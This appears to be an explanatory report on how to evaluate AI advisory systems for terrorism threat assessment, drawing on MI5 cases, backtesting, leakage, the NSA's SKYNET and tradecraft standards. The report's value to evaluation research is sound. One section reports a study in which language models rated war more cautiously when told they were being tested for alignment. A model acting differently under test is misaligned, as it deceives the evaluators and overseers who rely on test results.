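# Evaluating Decision-Support AI for Terrorism Threat Assessment with Human Decision-Makers

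## What the systems advise on, and what a correct decision is

Security services, police forces and border agencies use software to help them decide which reports to follow up, whom to stop at a border and how serious a threat is. An *advisory system* is software that scores, ranks or recommends, while a person makes the decision. These decisions involve *threat assessment*, which means judging how likely a person, group or situation is to lead to a terrorist attack, and how urgently to act. Evaluating an advisory system requires examining both its advice and what people do with it, because good advice can still lead to a bad decision or to no decision.

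On 22 May 2017, for example, Salman Abedi detonated a bomb at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena and killed 22 people. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had investigated him for a few months in 2014 as a possible match for someone seen acting suspiciously with a suspect, and had closed his file that July. By 2017 he was one of more than 20,000 "closed subjects of interest", people MI5 had once investigated and no longer considered a threat to national security.

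MI5 also had an automated process for searching those closed files for people who deserved a second look. Anderson (2017), a barrister whom the Home Secretary had asked to check MI5's internal reviews, disclosed in *Attacks in London and Manchester March-June 2017* that this process had identified Abedi before the attack. Saunders (2023), who chaired the public inquiry, later reported in *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* that Abedi's circumstances had met one of the preset triggers in a data process code-named CLEMATIS. MI5 noted this on 3 March 2017. Staff then checked whether to refer his file to a follow-up process, DAFFODIL, and arranged a meeting for 31 May, which was 89 days after the flag and nine days after the bombing.

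The software's flag looks right in retrospect, but the human step that should have followed, a meeting, came too late. Even an earlier meeting might not have saved anyone. Saunders concluded that this was not a missed opportunity, because the meeting might well have taken the matter no further and the file held nothing that MI5's investigators had not already seen. Anderson thought that further action could have followed if the process had finished in time. Both could be right, since MI5 could have taken further action and still not found the bomb.

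The accounts also differ on how many files the process picked out, which matters a good deal for evaluation. Anderson says Abedi's was one of "a small number", while Saunders says MI5 noted him along with "a significant number" of others. They may be describing different stages of the process, but neither gives a figure. Catching a future bomber was an impressive result if the triggers picked out 30 files from 20,000, but if they picked out 3,000, he had roughly a one-in-seven chance of being among them by luck. Saunders took the flag as a sign that the method is useful and deserves more investment. He may be right, but one hit from an unknown number of flags is weak evidence.

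### Three kinds of decision

**Ranking leads and suspects.** A *lead* is a report or name that someone must decide whether to investigate. MI5 uses the word slightly more narrowly, for new intelligence that is not linked to an existing investigation and that suggests, after a first sift, a possible risk to national security. The inputs are intelligence reports, checks against MI5's own databases and enquiries from foreign services. The output is a priority ranking. In the scheme Anderson describes, P1 covers credible and actionable intelligence of attack planning, and P2 covers other extremist activity of high or medium risk, such as travelling abroad to fight or supplying false documents. P3 covers cases that need more work to establish whether there is a threat, and P4 covers people who might re-engage, such as released terrorist prisoners. Each suspect within an investigation also has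 a tier, from main target down to marginal contact. When MI5 closes a file, the investigator rates the remaining risk.

Software is appealing because there are so many people to assess. MI5 had about 3,000 active subjects of interest in both 2017 and 2021, but the number of closed subjects from its priority investigations rose from about 20,000 to more than 40,000 over those four years.

Several people share these decisions. MI5 and the police sift new leads together. *The 2017 Attacks* (Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, 2018) describes two groups that handle investigations already under way. A joint team chaired by an MI5 manager makes the tactical plan. Above it, a group led by a senior police officer meets when arrests or similar action are in prospect. But MI5 twice suspended its investigation of Khuram Butt, in February 2016 and March 2017, without involving the police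 in either decision. Butt and two other men killed eight people at London Bridge on 3 June 2017.

Butt's case also shows the *options*, meaning the actions open to the decision-maker. MI5 began investigating him in mid-2015 on information that he wanted to carry out an attack. That September it rated the risk of his acting alone as medium, because his intent was strong and his capability weak. It suspended the investigation twice, both times when more urgent cases were absorbing its staff. In May 2017 MI5 reopened the investigation to decide whether to continue it. The options included pursuing Butt as part of another operation and monitoring him as a closed subject of medium residual risk. On 15 May a new assessment changed his rating from medium to "unresolved", which meant that MI5 needed more intelligence before it could rate him. A system that supplied only a risk score would not have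 covered the whole of MI5's decision, which was how to use scarce investigators on a man whom nobody could confidently rate.

**Screening travellers.** The system uses a traveller's identity, their journey and any watchlist records about them to determine whether to issue an alert. A border or police officer then decides whether to let the traveller through or to question, search or detain them, usually with far less time than an MI5 investigator has.

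The case of Youssef Zaghba, another of the London Bridge attackers, shows how much an alert depends on the database entry behind it. During a stop at Bologna airport in March 2016, he said that he was travelling to Turkey as a "terrorist", then quickly changed the word to "tourist". The Italian authorities entered him in a Europe-wide police and border database under a marker for serious crime, rather than one that would have automatically identified him as a national security risk. Anderson recounts that British border staff noted him passing through three times before the Italians deleted the entry in January 2017.

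**Setting a national threat level** means judging the threat to a whole country, not assessing an individual suspect. In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre does this using intelligence from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments, which also lend it staff. It chooses one of five levels: low, moderate, substantial, severe or critical. From August 2014, the level for Islamist terrorism was severe, meaning that an attack was "highly likely". It rose to critical for a few days after the Manchester bombing, until MI5 and the police were satisfied that no other plotters were at large.

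A judgement like this is awkward to score. The severe rating had been in force for more than two and a half years when a man drove into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in March 2017, the first of that year's run of attacks. According to Anderson's assessment, MI5 and the police had disrupted 13 Islamist plots between October 2013 and the Westminster attack. The rating looks sound if those plots count, but "highly likely" might seem too pessimistic to someone counting only completed attacks.

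Little is publicly known about how far AI is now used in these decisions, how accurate the tools are, or how often officers follow them. For leads, the CLEMATIS flag shows that MI5 was running automated triggers over closed files in 2017, and Saunders understood in 2023 that significant work on such data analysis was under way. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that the British security services used AI to make their work more effective. The remark, as reported, did not specify any decision. It could refer to ranking leads, screening travellers or preparing threat levels, or only to other work, such as translating documents.

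A year later McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. According to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026), the centre's job is to assess the dangers that AI creates and separate the real ones from hype. This description does not include using AI to rank terrorism leads, though the centre's name could suggest it.

### Counting errors

To illustrate the terms for errors, suppose an advisory system processes 1,000 leads, of which 10 are real threats, and recommends investigating or closing each one. The numbers are invented.

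| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System advises investigating | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| System advises closing | 2 | 938 | 940 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real threats, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A *false positive* is a harmless case treated as a threat, and the table has 52. A *false negative* is a real threat treated as harmless, and the table has two. Because the base rate is low, most of the leads the system picks out are harmless, even though it finds eight of the ten threats. Sceptics of validation rely heavily on this point.

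Saunders warned MI5 and the police against erring towards suspicion, even though a false negative may end in deaths. He argued that if they treat every piece of information that might suggest a risk as a priority, finite resources will not go where they can make the most difference. The suspensions of the Butt investigation illustrate the problem. Investigators who are busy with one case are not watching another, so a system that produces enough false positives can also cause a false negative. A harmless person also suffers when the police investigate them or stop them at an airport.

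Whatever numbers it contains, the table is also unrealistic because its columns give the true status of every lead. A real service learns the status of some leads by investigating them and may never learn the status of those it closes. This is known as the selective labels problem.

### Two meanings of "correct"

A decision can be correct because it turned out well, or because it was reasonable given what the decision-maker knew at the time. Some decisions in Abedi's file are correct by one standard but not the other.

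MI5 closed Salman Abedi's file in July 2014 because he had had little contact with people of interest, and it rated his residual risk as low. Less than three years later he carried out the Manchester Arena bombing, the deadliest of the 2017 attacks in the UK. Judged by outcome, the rating was a false negative. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry into the bombing, knew the outcome and still found the decision to close the file reasonable.

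MI5's handling of two pieces of intelligence that it received about Abedi in the months before the attack is a different matter. Anderson's published account was that MI5 had taken them to concern innocent activity or ordinary crime. The Independent quoted him as telling reporters that "with the benefit of hindsight, the wrong conclusions were drawn," which is a judgement by outcome. Saunders later heard from the officers themselves in closed session and found that the account was not accurate. The officer who first read the second piece had a pressing national security concern in mind, but did not raise it with colleagues straight away or write the report the same day. Because of the delay, MI5 missed the chance to take an investigative step which, in Saunders's view, was justified on what it knew or should have known. He could not say whether that step would have prevented the bombing,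 but the handling was at fault either way.

Anyone testing an advisory system has to pick one of these standards or find a way to use both. Scoring by outcome marks down a sensible closure that ended badly and gives full marks to a lucky guess, even though it looks more objective. It also depends on which outcomes are included. Anderson pointed out that a study of completed attacks alone might suggest that closed subjects are more dangerous than active ones, but the people behind the overwhelming majority of the 20 foiled plots were under active investigation. Scoring by reasonableness avoids the effect of luck, but someone has to judge what was reasonable, and more than one answer may be acceptable. MI5's witness told the inquiry that different investigators could acceptably reach different judgements.

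Judging whether a decision was reasonable also requires a good *decision record*, the file of what officers knew at the time, what they decided and why. In Abedi's case the record was incomplete. During 2015 and 2016 investigators treated him as a suspect without formally opening him as one, so nobody carried out the formal risk assessment that goes with closing a file. Neither MI5 nor the police had any record of whether the police had passed on messages between Abedi and a man later convicted of terrorism offences. Saunders also found that MI5's corporate position was sometimes a justification after the event that did not match what its officers had thought or done. An advisory system scored against such a justification would have lost points for disagreeing with reasons that nobody had held at the time.

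### Person, system, and the two together

Whichever standard the evaluator adopts, the comparison is between three arrangements: a person deciding alone, the system's recommendation treated as the decision, and a person deciding with the system's advice. The second serves as a baseline for the other two, even if nobody proposes letting the software decide alone.

*Joint performance*, meaning how often the person and the system together decide correctly, cannot be inferred from the other two results. Suppose the invented system above, which picks out eight of the ten real threats, passes its 60 recommendations to a reviewer who accepts five of the eight and dismisses the other three as harmless. Together they find five. If the same reviewer would have found six by reading all 1,000 leads unaided, the service finds fewer threats with the system than without it, even though the system alone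 picks out more than the reviewer, but it saves a great deal of reading. Joint performance also depends on timing. On 22 May 2017, the software's part of the Manchester file review was finished, but there was still no joint decision.

There are four main views on how to judge such systems. One is that evaluators should test a system on cases, either old ones, using only what the intelligence service knew at the time, or current ones, with the system's advice hidden from the people who decide. Another is that evaluators should judge the system's reasoning as they would an analyst's, against an intelligence service's written rules for sound analysis. Others hold that the only test worth much is one of people and system working together, because that is how the system will be used. The most sceptical view is that nobody can validate decisions of this kind, because real threats are too rare and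 the truth about most cases never comes out.

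## The view that a system should be judged on past and current cases

Some evaluators want to judge an advisory system by its record. They argue that before a service relies on the system's advice, it should check how that advice would have turned out in cases whose outcomes it already knows.

The practical argument for this approach is strong. A service that keeps decision records already has most of the material it needs. Running software over 1,000 old files costs little, and no one is kept off a flight or left unwatched because of the test. Evaluators can also repeat the test on the same files when a supplier delivers a new version, to see which threats it newly finds and which it newly misses. A trial with working officers is harder to repeat, because officers have other work to do and remember the cases they have seen.

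A record also shows whether a much simpler method would have done as well. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two large language models on whether armed conflicts would escalate, and a simple statistical formula beat both. The formula produces no explanations, so a reviewer who judged the systems by their explanations would probably have chosen one of the language models instead.

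### Running a backtest

A *backtest* runs a system on past cases using only what the service knew at the time, and scores the output on what followed. For Khuram Butt, the London Bridge attacker, it would go like this:

1. Evaluators fix a decision date. This could be 15 May 2017, when MI5 changed Butt's rating to "unresolved", 19 days before the attack.
2. They rebuild the file as it stood that day, with every report MI5 then held, in its original wording, and nothing that arrived or changed later.
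3. They run the system on the file and save its output, whether that is a score or a recommended option.
4. They compare the output with what happened over a period they chose beforehand, such as the next 12 months. Otherwise they could count a suspect who attacks six years later as a hit or a miss, whichever suited them.

They then do the same for a large sample of other files, most of them on harmless people, because they cannot tell from Butt's file alone how many false positives the system produces.

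If the system learns from past cases, its developers also have to train it on older cases and test it only on newer ones. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), a paper on forecasting armed conflict, uses this design. The task is to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed 130% of a recent baseline. In each of five countries, the earliest 60% of cases are for training and the latest 40% for testing, which gives 310 test cases, 21% of them escalations. Another 300 cases come from 12 countries whose data was not used to build the system.

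Splitting the files at random would be easier but worse, because two members of the same plot could end up on opposite sides of the split. The system could then recognise the second from what police learned by arresting the first. A split by date is closer to real use, where the system can learn only from past cases. However, the held-out files become less useful as a test each time developers look at the results and adjust the system, because they fit it a little more closely to those particular cases. A service that retests every version therefore needs a supply of new ones.

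### The scores

The invented example from the previous section is enough to show the main scores. In that example, the system flagged 60 of 1,000 leads, including eight of the ten real threats.

The system found 8 of the 10 threats, or 80%. It wrongly picked out 52 of the 990 harmless leads, a false-positive rate of about 5%. Of the 60 leads it picked, 8 were real threats, a precision of about 13%. An investigator will notice the precision most, because it determines how often following up a lead uncovers a real threat.

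If the system ranks leads, evaluators can measure precision among the top-ranked ones. This measure comes closest to MI5's problem of allocating scarce investigators. Suppose investigators have time for only 20 leads, and the top 20 include five of the ten real threats. Precision among the top 20 is then 25%, and the service has found half of the threats.

If a system gives probabilities, evaluators can check its *calibration*, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, if a well-calibrated system gives each of a large group of leads a 10% chance of being a real threat, about one in ten of them will turn out to be one.

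The *Brier score* combines accuracy and confidence in one number. Evaluators subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from each forecast, square the differences, and average the squares. Suppose a system gives three leads probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being a real threat, and only the first is. Its score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.02. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

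Calibration and the Brier score are easy to misread when threats are rare. A system that gave every one of the 1,000 leads a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated, since 1% of them are real. Its Brier score of 0.0099 would look excellent, but it would be useless for choosing whom to investigate. A second system might give the 60 leads it picks out a 13.3% chance each and the other 940 about 0.2%, matching how often each group proves real. It would find eight of the ten real threats, yet its Brier score would be 0.0089, only 0.001 better.

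*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the related problem of forecasters gambling. If many outcomes depend on one uncertain event, such as an election, a forecaster who commits to one result has an even chance of ranking first, ahead of a more honest rival. Terrorism cases are also linked. If most of the known attackers in a test came from one network, a system that happened to rate that network as high-risk would appear very accurate.

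For ranking leads, precision among the top-ranked and the share of threats found are more useful than a Brier score. Evaluators need to compare any score with that of a crude rule, such as flagging everyone or no one.

### Leakage

The reliability of a backtest depends on how accurately the case file is rebuilt. *Leakage* happens when information from after the decision date reaches the system, which can then get the right answer without predicting anything.

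The most ordinary source of hindsight in case files is the notes that staff add after an attack. Officers reopen the attacker's file, write summaries, merge duplicate entries and link him to his accomplices. A system trained on such files could learn that heavily edited ones tend to belong to attackers. Financial researchers have had the same problem with company accounts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases then no longer carried the original figures. A security service that overwrites old entries also cannot recover its files as they stood before an attack. It would have to start saving dated copies now and wait for new cases to test the system on.

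Language models introduce a different kind of leakage because their training data includes news. Asked to assess Salman Abedi as of July 2014, a model could rate him as dangerous because it was trained on coverage of the 2017 bombing. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this "temporal knowledge leakage". Deleting his name might not help, since his age, city and travel could be enough to identify him. Newspapers cover attackers, but almost nobody writes about the thousands of people whose files MI5 closed without incident. Leakage would therefore mainly inflate the share of threats found, which is probably the figure a service cares about most.

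Paleka and colleagues suggest testing a model only on events after its release, rather than after its training data ends, because they found that developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable. They asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year, and the response was that there was no record of a meeting. When they changed the prompt to give the cutoff as November, the response gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

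That rule does not help if the system can search for documents. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used 393 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but was updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. The absence of an event from a page can also reveal the answer. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the two countries'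 conflicts up to 2025 that showed no war.

They then measured how much this mattered on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. A language model's Brier score was 0.108 with leaky pages and 0.242 with clean ones, the latter barely better than answering 50% every time. They chose questions for which a page revealed the answer, so leakage would improve scores less in the average backtest. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 0.108 would have thought the model was a good forecaster.

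The choice of cases can also leak the answers. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all been resolved by January 2024. It could only have been resolved that early if the answer was yes. The same could happen with suspects. If evaluators include only people whose status the service has settled, and ask whether each will attack within ten years, anyone whose file is only five years old must be a "yes".

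El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching only copies of web pages saved before the cutoff, though they did not test this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes breaking the model's explanation into claims and checking when each became known. This should catch a model that cites a later trial, though it will probably miss one whose score rises because of the trial but whose explanation leaves it out.

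### Running the system on current cases

A *shadow run* avoids most of these problems. The service runs the system on current cases, hides its advice from the people who decide, and scores it later. Paleka and colleagues use the term "gold standard" for the equivalent test in forecasting, where forecasters answer unresolved questions and wait for the results. The outcome cannot leak because it does not exist yet. The system also has to work with the files as they arrive, late and incomplete.

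Hiding the system's advice from officers is essential. If they saw a warning, acted on it and prevented an attack, the warning could be recorded as a false positive. It would also be impossible to tell whether they would have acted without the warning.

Conflict researchers have something close to a shadow record in the ViEWS system, which has published monthly forecasts of conflict deaths in Africa and the Middle East since January 2022. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a newer model with those forecasts over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, giving the new model only the data available before each period began. The comparison is useful but a little uneven, because the ViEWS team made its forecasts before the deaths occurred, while the new model's designers could look up the results when they chose their settings. The ViEWS team had also tuned its system for forecasts up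 to 36 months ahead.

The main drawback of a shadow run is the time it takes. Before the Westminster attack, MI5 and the police were disrupting Islamist plots at a rate that would put perhaps four in a year's run, too few to distinguish a system that finds most plots from one that finds half. A longer run would include more plots, but before it ends the supplier may have replaced the system and attackers may have changed their methods. The selective labels problem affects shadow runs as much as backtests.

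A shadow run also carries somewhat more risk than a backtest. If the CLEMATIS flag on Abedi in March 2017 had been part of one, the evaluators would have held a correct warning about a future bomber that their own rules barred them from passing on. A service would have to decide in advance which warnings are serious enough to break the rule. It would then have to leave those cases, the ones it most wanted to learn from, out of the comparison or score them separately.

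### What tests of language models have found

Published results on security events come mostly from wars, which are more frequent and better documented than terrorist attacks. These results do not suggest that a service can rely on a language model's forecasts without checking them.

Nemkova tested whether models could predict escalation, defined as conflict deaths in a country over 30 days exceeding 130% of the recent baseline. The test set was the latest 40% of cases by date. It had 660 cases from 22 countries, and 132 were escalations. Nemkova scored the models on F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of escalations found and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as answering "yes" every time. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.374. A logistic regression, which is a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no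 outcome, scored 0.402 using 11 facts about recent violence and no country names.

The pattern of errors is more worrying than the averages. In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event, among them Myanmar and Somalia, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types and ignoring change over time. A threat-assessment model that did the same would rate every traveller from one country as dangerous and every traveller from another as safe. Its overall score might still look good, which is a good reason to report scores separately for different groups.

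The comparison is limited because the models received only a country name and a period, while the regression had figures on deaths and how they were changing. When Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.168 for GPT-4o and 0.252 for Llama. That is a bad sign, but event counts are still less information than the regression had, and far less than an investigator's file contains. Both models were also old by 2026. The regression did not do well either, since about 70% of its alarms in the least-covered countries were false.

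Newer models have had trouble with a different kind of forecasting. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, was right 49% of the time on events after its training cutoff, less often than if it had always answered "no" (57%). Yet it chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. Forecasting scientific advances is very different from forecasting terrorism, and later models may do better. But the result suggests that a model can understand a field well and still be poor at judging what will happen in it, so a service should not infer one ability from the other.

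### SKYNET and the shortage of known threats

In the best-documented test of this kind in counter-terrorism, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to identify al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from phone records. They described the work in *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012 that The Intercept later published.

The analysts had seven phones whose users they believed were couriers. For comparison, they picked 100,000 other phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. They described each phone by 80 features of its calls and movements. In companion slides that The Intercept also published, the agency listed some behaviours of interest, such as only receiving calls or frequently swapping handsets.

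The analysts held out each courier's phone in turn, trained the model on the other six and checked whether it could find the seventh, because testing on the phones used for training would have been worthless. With the threshold set so that the model missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns and added them to the training data. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, but the model ranked the known couriers slightly lower than before.

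These rates are low, but the agency wanted to scan about 55 million phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out that at 0.18%, the model would wrongly flag about 99,000 people. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag 4,400. If, hypothetically, 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the version with the 0.008% rate would find 50 of them in a list of 4,450, a precision of about 1%.

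The estimate that the model finds half of all couriers is also unreliable, because it is based on seven phones. If the model found four of the seven, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would be roughly 18% to 90%.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism. Nextgov quoted him as saying that there are very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that if the NSA used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless. According to the slides, the analysts held out each of the seven couriers, so the second criticism does not apply to the courier data. The slides did not make clear whether the analysts also used separate sets of random phones for training and for counting false positives. Either way, the shortage of known terrorists remains a problem. Ball told SC Magazine, for *Is an NSA algorithm really killing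 thousands of innocent people?*, that the type of model was good but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. The seven couriers the NSA had already found may not resemble those it had not found.

The analysts also ran the model on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. The agency had already "tasked" 21 of these, or selected them for surveillance, when a random draw would have contained fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that their approach was promising. The overlap is too large to be chance, but it only shows that the model partly matched the agency's existing suspicions. The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people with no link to terrorism, such as lorry drivers.

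Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the model gave its highest score to that of Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda. Nextgov attributes the score to his frequent reporting trips to conflict areas, which would make his movements look like a courier's. An evaluator would count the result as a success or a false positive depending on whether they accepted the NSA's label or Nextgov's simpler explanation.

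Nobody outside the NSA seems to know what became of the model. Popular Science, in *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, noted that the agency could since have refined it or thrown it out. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that human analysts were probably making the final decisions. That would have reduced the harm from a false positive, but someone would still have had to check the list.

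### Agreement with an expert

Counting tasked phones measures agreement with earlier human judgements. Evaluators often resort to measuring agreement when outcomes are scarce, as in a recent example from programmes to prevent violent extremism. In *AI as Decision Support in P/CVE Evaluation*, a research note in the journal Perspectives on Terrorism, Szmania (2026) used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to draft a monitoring and evaluation plan for a real programme that taught bystanders to recognise signs of concern. She then compared the plan with the published evaluation by outside experts. She concludes that such tools may speed up the early design of a programme, provided that people supply the judgement and ethical oversight.

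Comparing Copilot's plan with the experts' plan is a sensible way to find out whether Copilot can produce something a professional would recognise, but it measures agreement, not correctness. If Copilot's plan left out a measure that the experts used, Copilot may have missed something important, or the experts may have wasted their time on it. If both plans relied on asking participants how confident they felt, they would agree perfectly, but both could fail to detect whether anyone later reported a real concern. To test correctness, evaluators would need to know what the programme achieved and then check which plan would have revealed it.

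Another problem is that the experts' evaluation was public, so Copilot could have drawn on it through its training data or a web search. If it did, a close match would prove very little.

The note is about designing an evaluation and does not directly address how well Copilot would rank leads. But a service could easily apply the same method to threat assessment by checking how often a system's ratings match those in old files. A system that agreed with MI5's 2014 rating of Abedi as a low residual risk would then be scored as correct. Measuring agreement is still useful, because if a system disagrees with experienced officers on 40% of routine cases, someone should find out why before trusting either side.

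### Models that answer differently under test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way when it is tested as when it is in use. This is a safe assumption for an ordinary statistical model, because the same inputs give the same score, but it may not hold for language models.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." added at the start, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

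The sentence lowered average willingness by 13.4 points, from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell in all 20 models, though by very different amounts. It fell by about 5 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash and from about 27 to almost zero in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models, while with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. The chance of success, domestic support, military losses and economic cost all had less effect when the sentence was included, but Chupilkin found no clear evidence that civilian victims had more effect on average.

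Chupilkin avoids calling this deception. The experiment used one unusually blunt sentence and a very artificial task, and it does not show why the models responded as they did. It also concerned starting wars, and a model rating terrorism suspects might not shift in the same direction. During a test, such a model might recommend fewer arrests to appear restrained, or more to appear vigilant.

Even so, the finding matters for scenario tests, in which evaluators write imaginary cases and check the system's advice. Such cases tend to look like tests even when unlabeled. A rebuilt file in a backtest may also look like a test if evaluators have removed names or cut it off at an odd date. A system could pass by giving cautious, balanced advice, then weigh the same facts differently in real use. Evaluators would miss this if they checked only the final recommendation, because a model can reach the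 same answer from different priorities.

Chupilkin recommends varying whether the model is told it is being tested. An evaluator could run each scenario with and without a sentence announcing the test, change one fact at a time, and check whether the recommendation responds in the same way in both versions. Evaluators should also record exactly which version of the model they used, since suppliers can change it without notice. For an advisory system built on a language model, a shadow run offers a further check, because the files come from the ordinary workload. If the system recommends intervention in 6% of rebuilt files and 2% of similar live ones, the evaluators have reason to doubt the backtest.

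## The view that it should be judged on the quality of its reasoning

A security service has to decide today what to do about a lead, but may not learn for years whether it was right. Some evaluators therefore want to judge an advisory system's output as a senior officer judges an analyst's report, by reading it closely. They check whether the output identifies its sources, makes the uncertainty clear and considers other explanations, and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence.

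Judging the reasoning has clear advantages when outcomes are rare or hidden. A service that closes 940 leads may never learn which were real threats, but it can examine the reasoning behind each closure the same day. Evaluators can learn something from a single file, so a shortage of known terrorists matters much less. They can also find a fault in the reasoning before anyone acts on the advice.

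For example, if officers had been required to write down every plausible explanation, colleagues could have learned before the Manchester bombing of the concern about Salman Abedi that the MI5 officer had not shared. But the officer delayed writing the report, so they might still have learned of it too late.

Intelligence services already have written rules for sound analysis by people, such as stating sources and alternatives. These rules are called *tradecraft standards*. The US Congress ordered the American ones in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If software now does part of an analyst's job, it seems reasonable to hold it to the same rules.

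### Directive 203 and the scorecard

The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015 and 2023. The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, contains nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They must also make the analysis relevant to its readers, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgements, make accurate judgements, and use charts or maps where these help. The directive does not cover purely law enforcement information, so a police force would follow the standards only by choice.

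Under the rules, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts may not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse how probable an attack is with how good the evidence is.

The accuracy standard is less demanding than its name suggests. It requires analysts to make the most accurate judgement that the information allows, and not to avoid a difficult one for fear of being wrong. But much of the standard concerns clarity, so that someone can check the judgement later. A rater reading a new report cannot know whether it is right. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes ODNI's unpublished guide for raters. In the guide, the levels for eight of the standards run from "poor" to "excellent", but the levels for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe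 how the analyst worded the judgement.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) described MAST, a checklist for AI systems based on the nine standards. A team in a US public-private exchange programme developed the checklist in 2019. Blasch worked for the US Air Force, Sung for the Department of Homeland Security and Nguyen for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Users of the checklist rate a system as poor, fair, good or excellent on each of the nine criteria. The original scale ran from 0 to 3, but researchers at Arizona State University later used 1 to 4, which gives a total between 9 and 36.

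Blasch and colleagues rated three existing tools as an illustration. The ratings for WATCHMAN, which searches and links documents, add up to 25 out of a possible 27. Those for ACT, which matches chat messages to objects in surveillance video, add up to 17, including a zero for alternatives. They considered that zero acceptable because a person monitoring a site in real time has little time to weigh options. They rated WATCHMAN "good" for accuracy because it provides some narratives from several kinds of intelligence, but they did not report how often those narratives were right.

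### Rating one recommendation

Suppose a system produces this recommendation about an invented suspect: "Investigate K. urgently. He is likely to be preparing an attack. In March he rented a van and a garage to store equipment, and he is in contact with a convicted extremist." A month earlier, the system had advised closing K.'s file. A rater using the 1-to-4 scale might score six of the criteria like this:

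| Criterion | What the rater finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | No source for the contact, which could come from a phone record or a neighbour's guess | 1 |
| Uncertainty | "Likely" has a fixed meaning, but nothing explains why the chance is that high | 2 |
| Distinguishing evidence from judgement | The rentals are facts, but "to store equipment" is an assumption | 2 |
| Alternatives | None, though K. might be starting a removals business | 1 |
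| Logic | The facts are relevant, but they do not make an attack more likely than not | 2 |
| Change | No explanation for the reversal since last month | 1 |

That is 9 points out of 24. An officer can see from the ratings that she should next find out who reported the contact and whether K. has registered a business. She could not have learned this from a risk score of 82 alone.

Now suppose the supplier improves the output so that it names the source, explains the probability, sets out the removals business as an alternative explanation and mentions the new report that changed the advice. The ratings could rise to 24 out of 24 while the recommendation stayed the same. If K. really is moving furniture, the recommendation is still a false positive, despite the better documentation.

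### How far raters agree

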